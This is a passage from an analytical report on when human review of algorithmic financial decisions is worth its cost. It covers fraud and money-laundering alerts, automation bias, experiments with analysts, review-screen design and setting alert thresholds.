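Lonkar's *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for imperfect reviewers. It covers software that reads figures from documents such as bank statements and invoices. It combines the reviewer's two kinds of mistake into one number, the chance that a case is still wrong after review. A review is worth its cost when the chance of error beforehand exceeds that number plus c/L, the cost of the review as a share of the loss. This gives the same answer as the formula above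 if spoiling a right output costs as much as leaving a wrong one and c includes the delay. But the chance that a case is still wrong after review depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. For the adviser in the example, it is 6.8% when 10% of recommendations are wrong and 11.6% when 20% are. A firm that measured it once and kept the figure would misjudge the value of later checks if the algorithm's error rate changed.

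*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The criterion uses how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how common failures are. It applies most directly when a bank must choose between an analyst and a system for the same task. In human-in-the-loop verification, the analyst sees the system's answer first, so the analyst's accuracy when working alone may be a poor guide to d and f.

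Newer methods, known as learning to defer, train a model to choose which cases to hand over. Chow's rule uses only the algorithm's confidence, so it may send a person a case that the person finds just as hard. Learning to defer also estimates the chance that the person will be right. It hands over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the algorithm, even if the algorithm is fairly confident. The simplest versions count every mistake equally and ignore the reviewer's time, so a firm still has to add L, M, c and w.

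### Results from fraud review

The most detailed test in a banking setting comes from *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). The test used a public dataset of one million bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from anonymised real applications. One model flagged suspicious applications, and a second system divided these among a classifier and nine analysts, about a tenth each.

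The system estimated how likely the classifier and each analyst were to be right about a case, then looked for the assignment of cases with the lowest expected cost that fit everyone's workload. In the main scenarios, a wrongly rejected applicant cost about 6% as much as a missed fraud. The table gives the average cost per 100 flagged cases, counting a missed fraud as 1, when the first model flagged 5% or 15% of honest applicants.

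| Who decides | Cost at 5% | Cost at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the bank rejects every flagged case | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, cases assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| A rival method with a separate model of each analyst | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The system of Alves and colleagues | 3.4 | 3.19 |

At the 5% level, adding analysts at random cut the cost by about 13% compared with the classifier alone, and assigning the cases well cut it by a further 15%. Alves and colleagues also varied the cost of a wrongful rejection, giving six scenarios in all. They reported that the new system reduced cost by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the rival method in five scenarios. The result was inconclusive in the sixth, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a wrongful rejection, fewer honest applicants were flagged, and the new system did no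 better than random assignment.

These costs leave out the analysts' pay. At the 5% level, the new system saved 1.18 missed frauds per 100 cases compared with the classifier alone, and it needed 90 human reviews to do so. If each review costs €30, the reviews save money only if a missed fraud costs more than about €2,300. At the 15% level, the break-even cost is about €3,300.

The analysts were also simulated. Alves and colleagues built them so that each would, on average, cost less than rejecting every flagged case, so the test cannot show that real analysts would do better than automatic rejection. Real data is generally scarce. The 50 analysts in *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023), a fraud dataset for this kind of research, were simulated too.

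Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, looked for the most a human review can cost and still save money. They used 15 public datasets, including card fraud and credit, and simulated the reviewers. The algorithm sent a case to a reviewer when the evidence did not clearly favour one answer. When a missed case cost five times as much as a false alarm, a review saved money if it cost less than 0.82 times as much as a false alarm. When a missed case cost 50 times as much, the limit rose to 4.35 times. If a false alarm costs €20, these limits are about €16 and €87. Reviews saved money only while reviewers were wrong in fewer than 18% of cases.

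Their cheapest method sent 71.9% of cases to a person, at an average cost of 0.021 per case. With that many reviews, the average can be that low only if a review costs less than about 0.03 times as much as a false alarm, or 60 cents in the €20 example. A bank that wants to save labour could not use that result.

### When the error chance is wrong

The formula needs the true chance that an output is wrong, but a firm usually has only the algorithm's own estimate. An algorithm is calibrated if its estimates match the actual error rates, so that about 5% of the cases it gives a 5% chance of error are wrong. If 10% of those cases are actually wrong, the firm in the advice example will still leave them unchecked and lose an average of €29 on each.

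The rates estimated by the classifier that Alves and colleagues used differed from the actual rates by an average of 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points, on data weighted by the cost of errors. A gap of 4.8 points could easily move a case across a threshold of 7.2%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule is not the best rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A bank could, for example, set one threshold for alerts that its system would dismiss and another for those it would escalate.

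*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes calibrated probabilities and perfect reviewers, although it recommends checking calibration before setting a threshold. It leaves imperfect reviewers to future work and calls the extension straightforward. The mathematics is easy, but allowing for an imperfect reviewer raises the threshold at least fourfold in the advice example.

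The correction rate isn't fixed either. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), 30% of drafts contained errors, but a reviewer who was told the figure was 3% looked things up less often and let more errors through. The prompt stated the costs of checking and of errors, so the experiment is weak evidence about bank staff. Still, a firm that tells its advisers the software is 97% accurate may lower d, and so raise the error rate above which checking is worth its cost.

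A test that finds no errors also proves less than it seems to. Lonkar shows that a firm needs about 2,995 checked outputs with no errors to be 95% sure that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong. This assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, for example because one supplier's invoices all confuse the software, the firm needs more. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which tests a money-laundering model on simulated costs, allows for this by treating each whole day as one unit of evidence, because payments made on the same day are related.

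Evidence on error rates can also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes that a firm automate decisions for a range of scores only while recent random checks show an acceptable error rate. Deng tested this with simulated checks on past data from online purchases, card payments and bitcoin transactions. If fraud patterns did not change, the system could decide 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases respectively. People still had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases, because some of the automated decisions needed checking.

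Deng then allowed for a small change in fraud patterns, with risk rising in each period by 2.5% of the maximum the firm would accept. A period was a day for purchases and an hour for card payments. Automation fell to 5.4% for both purchases and card payments, and to 59.5% for bitcoin. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fast risk can change, no amount of past checking can guarantee that today's automated decisions are safe.

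### When the firm doesn't bear the loss

In the advice example, L is the full loss from a wrong recommendation. The client bears most of that loss, while the firm pays for the review. Suppose the firm expects to pay only a tenth of that loss in compensation, because few clients complain and some complaints fail. If the firm counts only its own losses, L and M are €200 each, and the break-even rises from 7.2% to 37.5%. The firm would then not check a recommendation with a 30% chance of being wrong, although the check would save the client far more than it costs.

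A firm might argue that clients pay for reviews through higher fees, and that some would prefer cheaper advice with more errors. This is a fair point for clients who understand the choice, but it is weaker for those who cannot tell a suitable product from an unsuitable one, and they most need advice. The firm is responsible for suitability whether or not it checks. A firm that wants to respect that duty should use the client's loss in the formula and its own costs for c and w.

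Money laundering widens the gap because the losses from a missed case fall on victims of crime and the public. Fines make the bank bear some of these losses, but they depend on what supervisors find as well as on the harm done.

### Losses that are hard to price

No one can say what a missed case of terrorist financing costs in euros. *KONTOGRAPH* assigns €35 to an investigation and €12 to inconveniencing a customer, which are among the easier costs to estimate.

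A firm that cannot price a missed case can use the formula to work out how much one would have to cost for a check to be worthwhile. Suppose a system wants to dismiss alerts that each have a 0.5% chance of being real. An analyst's review costs €35 and would catch half of the real cases, but the analyst would also wrongly report 2% of the innocent customers, at a cost of €500 each. Checking then pays if a missed case costs more than about €18,000. A manager who cannot give an exact cost may still be quite sure whether it is above or below that figure. However, the result depends on the 0.5% estimate, and few banks know that figure well.

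Some losses should not be added into a single total. Lonkar proves that a weighted average can rank a system first even if it fails completely on the most important criterion. The paper proposes a separate maximum error rate for each critical kind of mistake, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it. An insurer could apply this to advice by setting a strict limit on recommendations that leave a family without cover, and using the formula only for errors that cost money. Someone still has to choose the limit, which is partly a judgement about how much the harm matters.

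A single value of L can mislead even when every loss is in euros. In the card-payment data that Deng used, fraud's share of the money approved was 3.17 times its share of the number of payments approved. In the bitcoin data, the ratio was 0.043. A check on large card payments may therefore be worth its cost when a check on the average payment is not.

### Errors that nobody can undo

The loss from an error depends on whether someone can repair it later. *Counting the Bandages* gives an example from an experiment with management consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4, an early large language model, handled it badly. Those who used it after a short introduction to prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner, but the share of right answers fell from 84.5% to 60.0%. The time saved was worthwhile only if someone could find and repair a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's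 time.

Instant payments are much harder to undo. Brazil's Pix system settles transfers in seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse them. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims in 2025. In one case, criminals moved R$863,000 from five victims through four rounds of transfers in under five hours.

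Suppose a bank can hold a suspicious €2,000 payment for review. The reviewer is as good as the adviser in the earlier example, time and delay again cost €35, and wrongly stopping an honest payment costs €50. If the bank could recover 90% of a fraudulent payment afterwards, L would be €200 and a check would be worth its cost only when the chance of fraud was above 36%. If it could recover only 9%, L would be €1,820 and the break-even would fall to 4%. A bank that used one average loss for both kinds of payment would check too many of those it could largely recover and too few of those it couldn't. The cost of waiting also changes with the reviewers' backlog, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out, so the 4% break-even would change too.

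The same reasoning applies to advice. A client can usually switch from an unsuitable fund to a better one, at some cost, but giving up a guaranteed pension for a lump sum is often final, so a check before that decision is worth much more than one a month later.

### Errors that happen together

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, each to a different client and each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and each error costs €2,000. If the errors are independent, about 20 clients receive bad advice and lose €40,000 between them. If all the errors depend on one possible fault in the software, there is a 98% chance that nobody loses anything and a 2% chance that all 1,000 clients lose money, €2 million in total. The average loss is €40,000 either way, and 2% is below the break-even of 7.2%, so by the formula no single recommendation is worth checking.

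Yet a few checks would be very valuable against the shared fault, because one discovery allows the firm to stop all 1,000 outputs. The formula leaves out this benefit, since it counts only the correction of the output under review. If an adviser reads 20 recommendations before the firm sends any, and has a 50% chance of noticing the fault in each, the adviser is almost certain to find it. The 20 checks cost about €1,500, including losses from recommendations that the adviser makes worse, and they prevent an average loss of nearly €40,000.

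A firm may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid the €2 million loss, because it may not have the money to compensate everyone at once. A household may insure its home for the same reason, even though the premium is higher than its average loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value.

This argument is dangerous because a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any check. A firm that relies on it should be able to name the fault, estimate how many outputs it would affect and explain how a reviewer would notice it, which is often the hardest part. If the fault is like the earlier example of a risk profile set too high for every client over 60, an adviser who misses it in the first file will probably miss it in the other 19. The correction rate is then close to zero, and reading more files one at a time adds cost without finding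 the error.

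## Designing the check so that reviewers find errors

The correction rate and the spoiling rate depend on the reviewer's skill and on how the firm organises the review. The firm chooses who reviews, what they see, when they see the algorithm's answer, how much time they have and how much effort it takes to disagree. Most experiments on these choices come from medicine, computer security and online tasks, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect in a bank than to its size.

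### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an adviser recommends an unsuitable fund because the software chose it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the software did not flag. Experiments often test only errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that it did not test errors of omission.

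One cause of automation bias is that checking an answer can take much more effort than accepting it. Another is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes how officials in Catalan prisons see a rating of an inmate's risk of reoffending from a program called RisCanvi, then confirm or change it. Officials disagreed with the program only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers all ratings, so these figures do not show how many errors officials let through, but they suggest that officials rarely questioned the high-risk ratings.

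The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from an algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake. Research cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. An analyst who has seen the software wrongly flag a customer's wedding gifts as suspicious may dismiss its next alert too quickly.

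Automation bias lowers the correction rate and algorithm aversion raises the spoiling rate, and both can occur in the same team. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with an answer people had already reached, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where they were right. A firm that warns staff not to trust the software may therefore find that they accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice.

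### Choosing the reviewer

A reviewer adds most when they are better at the task than the algorithm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments. It measures differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results vary. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in human-in-the-loop verification.

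People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

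The hotel reviewers lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%, so by the formula from the previous section, they spoiled more answers than they corrected. If they corrected a fifth of the AI's wrong answers, they must have spoiled about 13% of its right ones. Such a check can still be worthwhile if missed errors do much more harm than spoiled answers.

Newer AI has not changed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and the second figure is less certain than the first because only 171 of the results included the AI working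 alone.

Experience only partly helps a reviewer resist wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

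A firm should test reviewers on cases where the algorithm is wrong. It can also give them cases where they have information the algorithm lacks. An adviser who knows that a client is about to divorce has an advantage over software that uses only the questionnaire, even if the software is better at choosing funds.

### What fraud analysts did with scores and explanations

Two experiments tested the same three professional fraud analysts on real card payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model approved low-risk payments and rejected high-risk ones, and the analysts reviewed the rest. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the transaction data, then added the model's score, and finally an explanation. The explanation listed the six factors that had moved the score most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered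 it. The analysts reviewed 200 payments in each of the first two stages and 300 with each of three explanation methods.

Half of the payments in that sample were fraudulent, far more than analysts normally see. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment at the real fraud rate of 15%, with 500 payments per variant. They also let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague and tested fake explanations made of random factors.

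| What the analysts saw | Experiment | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 2021 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 2021 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and explanation | 2021 | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 43.0–50.3 |
| Data only | 2022 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 2022 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and explanation | 2022 | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 57.7–67.3 |
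| Data, score and random explanation | 2022 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In the second, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, mainly because they rejected fewer legitimate payments. Adding explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and random explanations worked about as well as real ones.

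Accuracy is a weak measure here, as it is for laundering alerts, because approving every payment would have been more accurate than the analysts' decisions in any variant. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also calculated lost revenue as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The loss was 9.5% with the data alone, 8.9% with the score and between 9.7% and 11.6% with explanations, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

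Most of the time saved in the second experiment came from fewer escalations. Analysts who saw the score escalated 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%. Because the experiment counted ten extra minutes for each escalation, this accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case. Those seconds are a real saving only if the analysts were right to be more confident.

Explanations still increased confidence. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with an explanation. A firm that asks its staff whether explanations are helpful may therefore be told yes even if the explanations do not help them find errors.

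Both experiments had only three analysts, who went through the stages in the same order, so practice and fatigue may explain some of the differences. The model was also uncertain about the payments used, so its score had little to add. The experiments are still the closest available to a bank's work, because professionals did their normal task on real data.

Later work has replaced lists of factors with written text, and the evidence remains mixed. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether analysis written by a large language model helped people predict incomes and reoffending. It found no significant change in their accuracy or in how often they wrongly followed or rejected the AI. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that finds money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Three analysts used it for a month and reported that its written explanations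 reduced their mental effort. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%, but this came from the whole system, and there was no controlled test of the analysts' decisions.

In *ContextBuddy* (2025), guidance on which features of a computer-security alert to inspect raised analysts' accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% and cut their average time from 187 to 142 seconds. The percentages are consistent with 13 participants reviewing four alerts each, so the experiment needs repeating on a larger scale.

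### When explanations help

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error if checking it takes much less work than doing the task again. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one, which was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

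The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but people accepted fewer in large mazes, which were hard to solve alone. When the AI instead gave the route in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. When the highlighting changed colour after the route crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version.

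The maze explanations always revealed the error, which many real explanations do not. A list of factors behind a laundering score might include "large incoming payment" and "new counterparty", but both can be true whether the money is criminal or an inheritance, so the analyst still has to find out where it came from. A more useful explanation would be "inheritance, see the notary's letter of 3 March", with a link to the letter, because the analyst can open it and check whether the name and amount match.

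Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong answers, because a fluent explanation can make an answer seem checked. Vasconcelos and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and when it was wrong, they did worse than people with no AI.

The two meta-analyses also differ on the effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it explained its answers. People can gain in this way by accepting more answers from an accurate AI, so the result doesn't show that explanations help them catch its errors. The researchers also describe this part of the 2026 analysis as exploratory.

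A firm should test an explanation by showing reviewers outputs the firm knows are wrong, with and without the explanation. If reviewers correct no more errors with the explanation, it adds reading time and may give them false confidence.

### When to show the algorithm's answer

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the algorithm's output keeps it from anchoring their judgement. Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge the guilt of defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong help reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgement. The first experiment had 150 participants from the general public, who each saw only one wrong AI answer, so it is weak evidence about staff who work with the same system for years.

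In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, people who decided before seeing the algorithm's suggestion accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that measures of this kind also made people accept fewer right ones, which is a drawback in addition to the extra time. Participants in the meal experiment did best with the arrangements they liked and trusted least, so a firm should expect complaints.

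A further step is to withhold the recommendation altogether. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this with 167 professional security analysts, who sorted emails that staff had reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money). Bono works for Microsoft, which made the AI agent in the test. The agent had made no mistakes on the sample, so Bono planted some by reversing its verdict and giving a plausible reason.

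Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the harmful emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. The first group also received the flagged emails at the start of the queue, which may explain part of the gap. Seeing the verdict made no significant difference when the agent had wrongly flagged a harmless email.

Hiding the verdict increased false alarms. Analysts without the agent flagged 35% of the harmless emails that it had correctly cleared, while analysts who saw its verdict flagged 14%. If a firm reviews 1,000 emails that the agent has cleared and 5% of them are harmful, then at these rates analysts who don't see the verdict would catch about 15 more harmful emails and raise about 200 more false alarms, or about 14 extra false alarms for each extra catch. If only 0.5% are harmful, they would raise about 144 extra false alarms for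 each extra catch. Hiding the verdict therefore suits cases where the algorithm is often wrong or a miss would do serious harm.

Bono concluded instead that analysts should not review emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with it. This is reasonable if the analysts must see the agent's verdict, but weaker if the firm can hide it, since the control group caught 83% of the errors.

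### Adding a second reviewer

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which people don't have to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI each decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The procedure amounts to a majority vote among two people and an algorithm.

A test on past judgements by 1,229 people compared the voting procedure with giving people the AI's advice. The vote was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Nobody worked under this procedure, so the test leaves out effects such as a first reviewer taking less care because a colleague may decide the case.

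If everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of the vote is easy to calculate. Let h be each person's chance of being right and a the algorithm's. The vote is right when both the first person and the algorithm are right, or when one of them is right and the second person agrees:

accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

If two people who are each right 70% of the time and an algorithm that is right 77% of the time decide by majority vote, and their errors are independent, the vote is right about 81% of the time. The vote is more accurate than that algorithm alone if each person is right more than 65% of the time. If the algorithm is right 97% of the time, each person needs to be right more than 85% of the time for the vote to be more accurate.

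The vote has a serious weakness for a firm that mainly worries about the algorithm's errors. People tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, and when the AI was wrong, the vote was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who had received advice. The overall gain came from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. An insurer that wants fewer wrong quotes may accept this, but a bank that worries about missing terrorist financing may not.

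The bank can change the rule so that a second reviewer cannot simply outvote a colleague who is suspicious. It can also make its best analysts the second reviewers. Analysts in the weakest third gained 17 points over AI advice when the second reviewer came from the strongest third, and lost about one point when the second reviewer was also weak.

Another option is to divide the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people received separate parts of the problem without the AI's answers. For example, software could add up a client's assets while the adviser decides, without seeing a risk score, whether the client could live with a loss.

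### Time, incentives and the effort of disagreeing

Strict time limits can make reviewers less accurate. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right half the time. A 30-second limit for earning a bonus lowered accuracy and made people worse at telling good advice from bad. They took about 20 seconds on average, so the pressure made them rush even when they had time left. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes the wider evidence on time pressure and automation bias as inconclusive and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

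A firm can calculate how far the correction rate can fall before a faster review stops saving money. In the advice example from the previous section, halving the review time saves €15 per recommendation. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, the shorter review saves money overall only if the correction rate, which was 50%, stays above 42.5%. A manager who sets a quota without measuring the correction rate cannot know whether the quota saves money.

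Evidence is mixed on whether financial incentives help reviewers find errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Haduong and Smith gave everyone 50 cents for a right answer and, in one condition, took away 80 cents for a wrong one. The penalty tended to make people worse at using advice. The tasks may explain the difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, where effort helps, whereas Haduong and Smith used fake hotel reviews, which people can hardly detect however hard they try. Penalties may also discourage reviewers from taking responsibility for an override.

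The effort of overriding matters too. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Many review screens require one click to approve but a long form to reject. The ACPR's concern that reviewers take on more responsibility by contradicting the algorithm suggests another reason they could hesitate to override it, and a manager who questions only the overrides makes this worse.

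The simplest remedy is to require the same work to approve a case as to reject it, for example one sentence and a link to the evidence. This slows down approvals. For a team that handles 1,000 cases a month, an extra minute per case adds about 17 hours of work a month.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

People who only approve an algorithm's answers may lose the ability to work without it, yet the firm depends on them most when the system fails or criminals change their methods. Berger and colleagues cite this risk as an argument against using AI mainly as an adviser. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their results do not show how working with AI affects skills over time. How fast fraud analysts or financial advisers lose their skills is therefore unknown.

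Reviewers who decide before seeing the algorithm's output stay in practice, because they do the whole task each time. If this takes too long to do for every case, the firm can hide the output in a random tenth of cases. This also gives the firm independent answers to compare with the algorithm's, as hand-labelling did at the bank in the ACPR's sanctions-screening example.

Firms can also plant errors to keep reviewers alert. If the algorithm wrongly dismisses one alert in 500 and an analyst reads 20 a day, the analyst will see a real error about once every five weeks and may stop expecting one. The evidence for planting errors is indirect. In the *Counting the Bandages* experiment, a reviewer who believed that errors were rare looked fewer things up, so seeing errors more often should encourage checking. Planting two cases per hundred adds 2% to the workload. The firm should tell staff about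 the planted cases and must ensure that none reaches a client or the financial intelligence unit.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the output | Less harm from wrong answers (Agudo and colleagues) | A full review each time, and more rejection of good advice |
| Withhold the recommendation | Analysts missed 17% of wrongly cleared emails instead of 46% (Bono) | False alarms on 35% of correctly cleared emails instead of 14% |
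| Show evidence against the output | Worked in mazes where the explanation exposed the error (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Software that can find conflicting facts |
| Second independent review | 4.45 points more accurate overall, but worse when the AI was wrong (Berger and colleagues) | A second person in 22–49% of cases |
| Plant errors | Indirect | About 2% more cases, and safeguards to contain them |
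| Lower quotas | A time limit lowered accuracy (Haduong and Smith); the benefit of extra time is less clear | More staff time per case |
| Make approving and overriding equally easy | People corrected more when it took less effort (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Slower approvals |

### One screen, step by step

A bank could combine several of these remedies in one procedure. Suppose €60,000 arrives in the account of a retired teacher, who sends €45,000 of it abroad two days later. The monitoring system raises an alert, and a second program recommends closing the alert because the money was an inheritance.

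1. The analyst opens the case and sees the customer's record, the recent transactions and the documents on file. The screen does not show the score or the recommendation, and it does not highlight any payment.
2. The analyst answers two questions: where did the money come from, and where did it go? Each answer needs a link to a document or the words "no evidence". Here a notary's letter confirms the inheritance, but nothing explains the transfer abroad.
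3. The analyst chooses "close", "escalate" or "need more information" and gives a one-sentence reason. In this case the analyst escalates.
4. The screen then shows the recommendation, the facts that support it and any facts in the file that conflict with it, with a link to each. The analyst can see that the program matched the incoming payment to the notary's letter and ignored the outgoing one.
5. The analyst keeps or changes the decision. Both options need one sentence and the same number of clicks, and the system saves the first answer as well as the final one.
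6. If the analyst's first answer differed from the program's, a second analyst repeats steps 1 to 3 without seeing either answer. This happens even if the first analyst has changed their mind, because the program may have talked them out of a sound suspicion.
7. If the two analysts still disagree, they discuss the case for a few minutes. If one of them remains suspicious, they escalate it.

The procedure takes more time than a single review. If each review takes ten minutes, 100 alerts take about 17 hours. The average rate of disagreement in the data that Berger and colleagues used was 33%. At that rate, 33 alerts need a second review, which adds five and a half hours. Two planted cases add another 20 minutes, so the total is about 35% higher, before any time for discussion. A bank that cannot spend this much time on every alert can use the second review only where a missed case would do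 the most harm.

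## Deciding which money-laundering alerts people review

The step-by-step review in the previous section takes too long for a bank to use on every alert. Many banks rank their alerts by score, give analysts those above a threshold, and let software close the rest or leave them until they expire. Nobody looks at the alerts below the threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can do more harm than careless reviews above it.

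### Setting the threshold

A bank can find a sensible threshold by experiment:

1. Give each alert a score, or give each customer one combined score if several alerts concern the same person.
2. Divide the scores into bands and draw a random sample from every band, including those below the current threshold.
3. Have analysts investigate the samples like any other case, without knowing which band each came from.
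4. Count how many cases in each band lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The share that do is the band's SAR yield.
5. Compare the yields below the threshold with a tolerated miss rate, and lower the threshold if they are too high.
6. Record the samples, the results, the decision and who made it. Repeat the test regularly, and whenever products, customers or criminal methods change.

Analysts should not know an alert's band, because people who expect to find nothing tend to look less carefully. The bank should choose the tolerated miss rate before it sees the results, because managers who have seen them can find a reason to tolerate any rate.

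Alerts with higher scores should lead to reports more often. If alerts in a lower score band lead to reports more often than those in a higher one, the scores rank customers badly, and the bank has to change how the system awards points, because moving the threshold would not fix the ranking.

Below-threshold testing, or reviewing a sample of cases under the threshold, is much easier than searching transactions that raised no alert. Laundering may account for one in 200 low-scoring alerts, compared with about one in 99,000 unflagged transactions in the first section's example. However, these tests cannot find laundering that the system never scored.

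### Ten thousand alerts a month

Suppose a monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 are suspicious enough to report. An analyst needs 30 minutes to review each alert, so reviewing all 10,000 takes 5,000 hours. The table divides the alerts into five bands.

| Score | Alerts | Suspicious | Yield | Hours to review | Hours per suspicious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 500 |
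| 25–39 | 2,000 | 26 | 1.3% | 1,000 | 38 |
| 40–59 | 2,500 | 100 | 4% | 1,250 | 12.5 |
| 60–79 | 1,000 | 170 | 17% | 500 | 2.9 |
| 80–100 | 500 | 200 | 40% | 250 | 1.25 |

If the bank automatically closes the 6,000 alerts that score below 40, it saves 3,000 hours a month and misses 30 suspicious cases. Analysts read the other 4,000, of which almost 12% are worth reporting, compared with 5% of all 10,000 alerts.

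The suspicious cases the bank misses make up 0.5% of the alerts it closes and 6% of all its suspicious cases. A board that sees only the first figure may not realise that one suspicious case in 17 goes unread.

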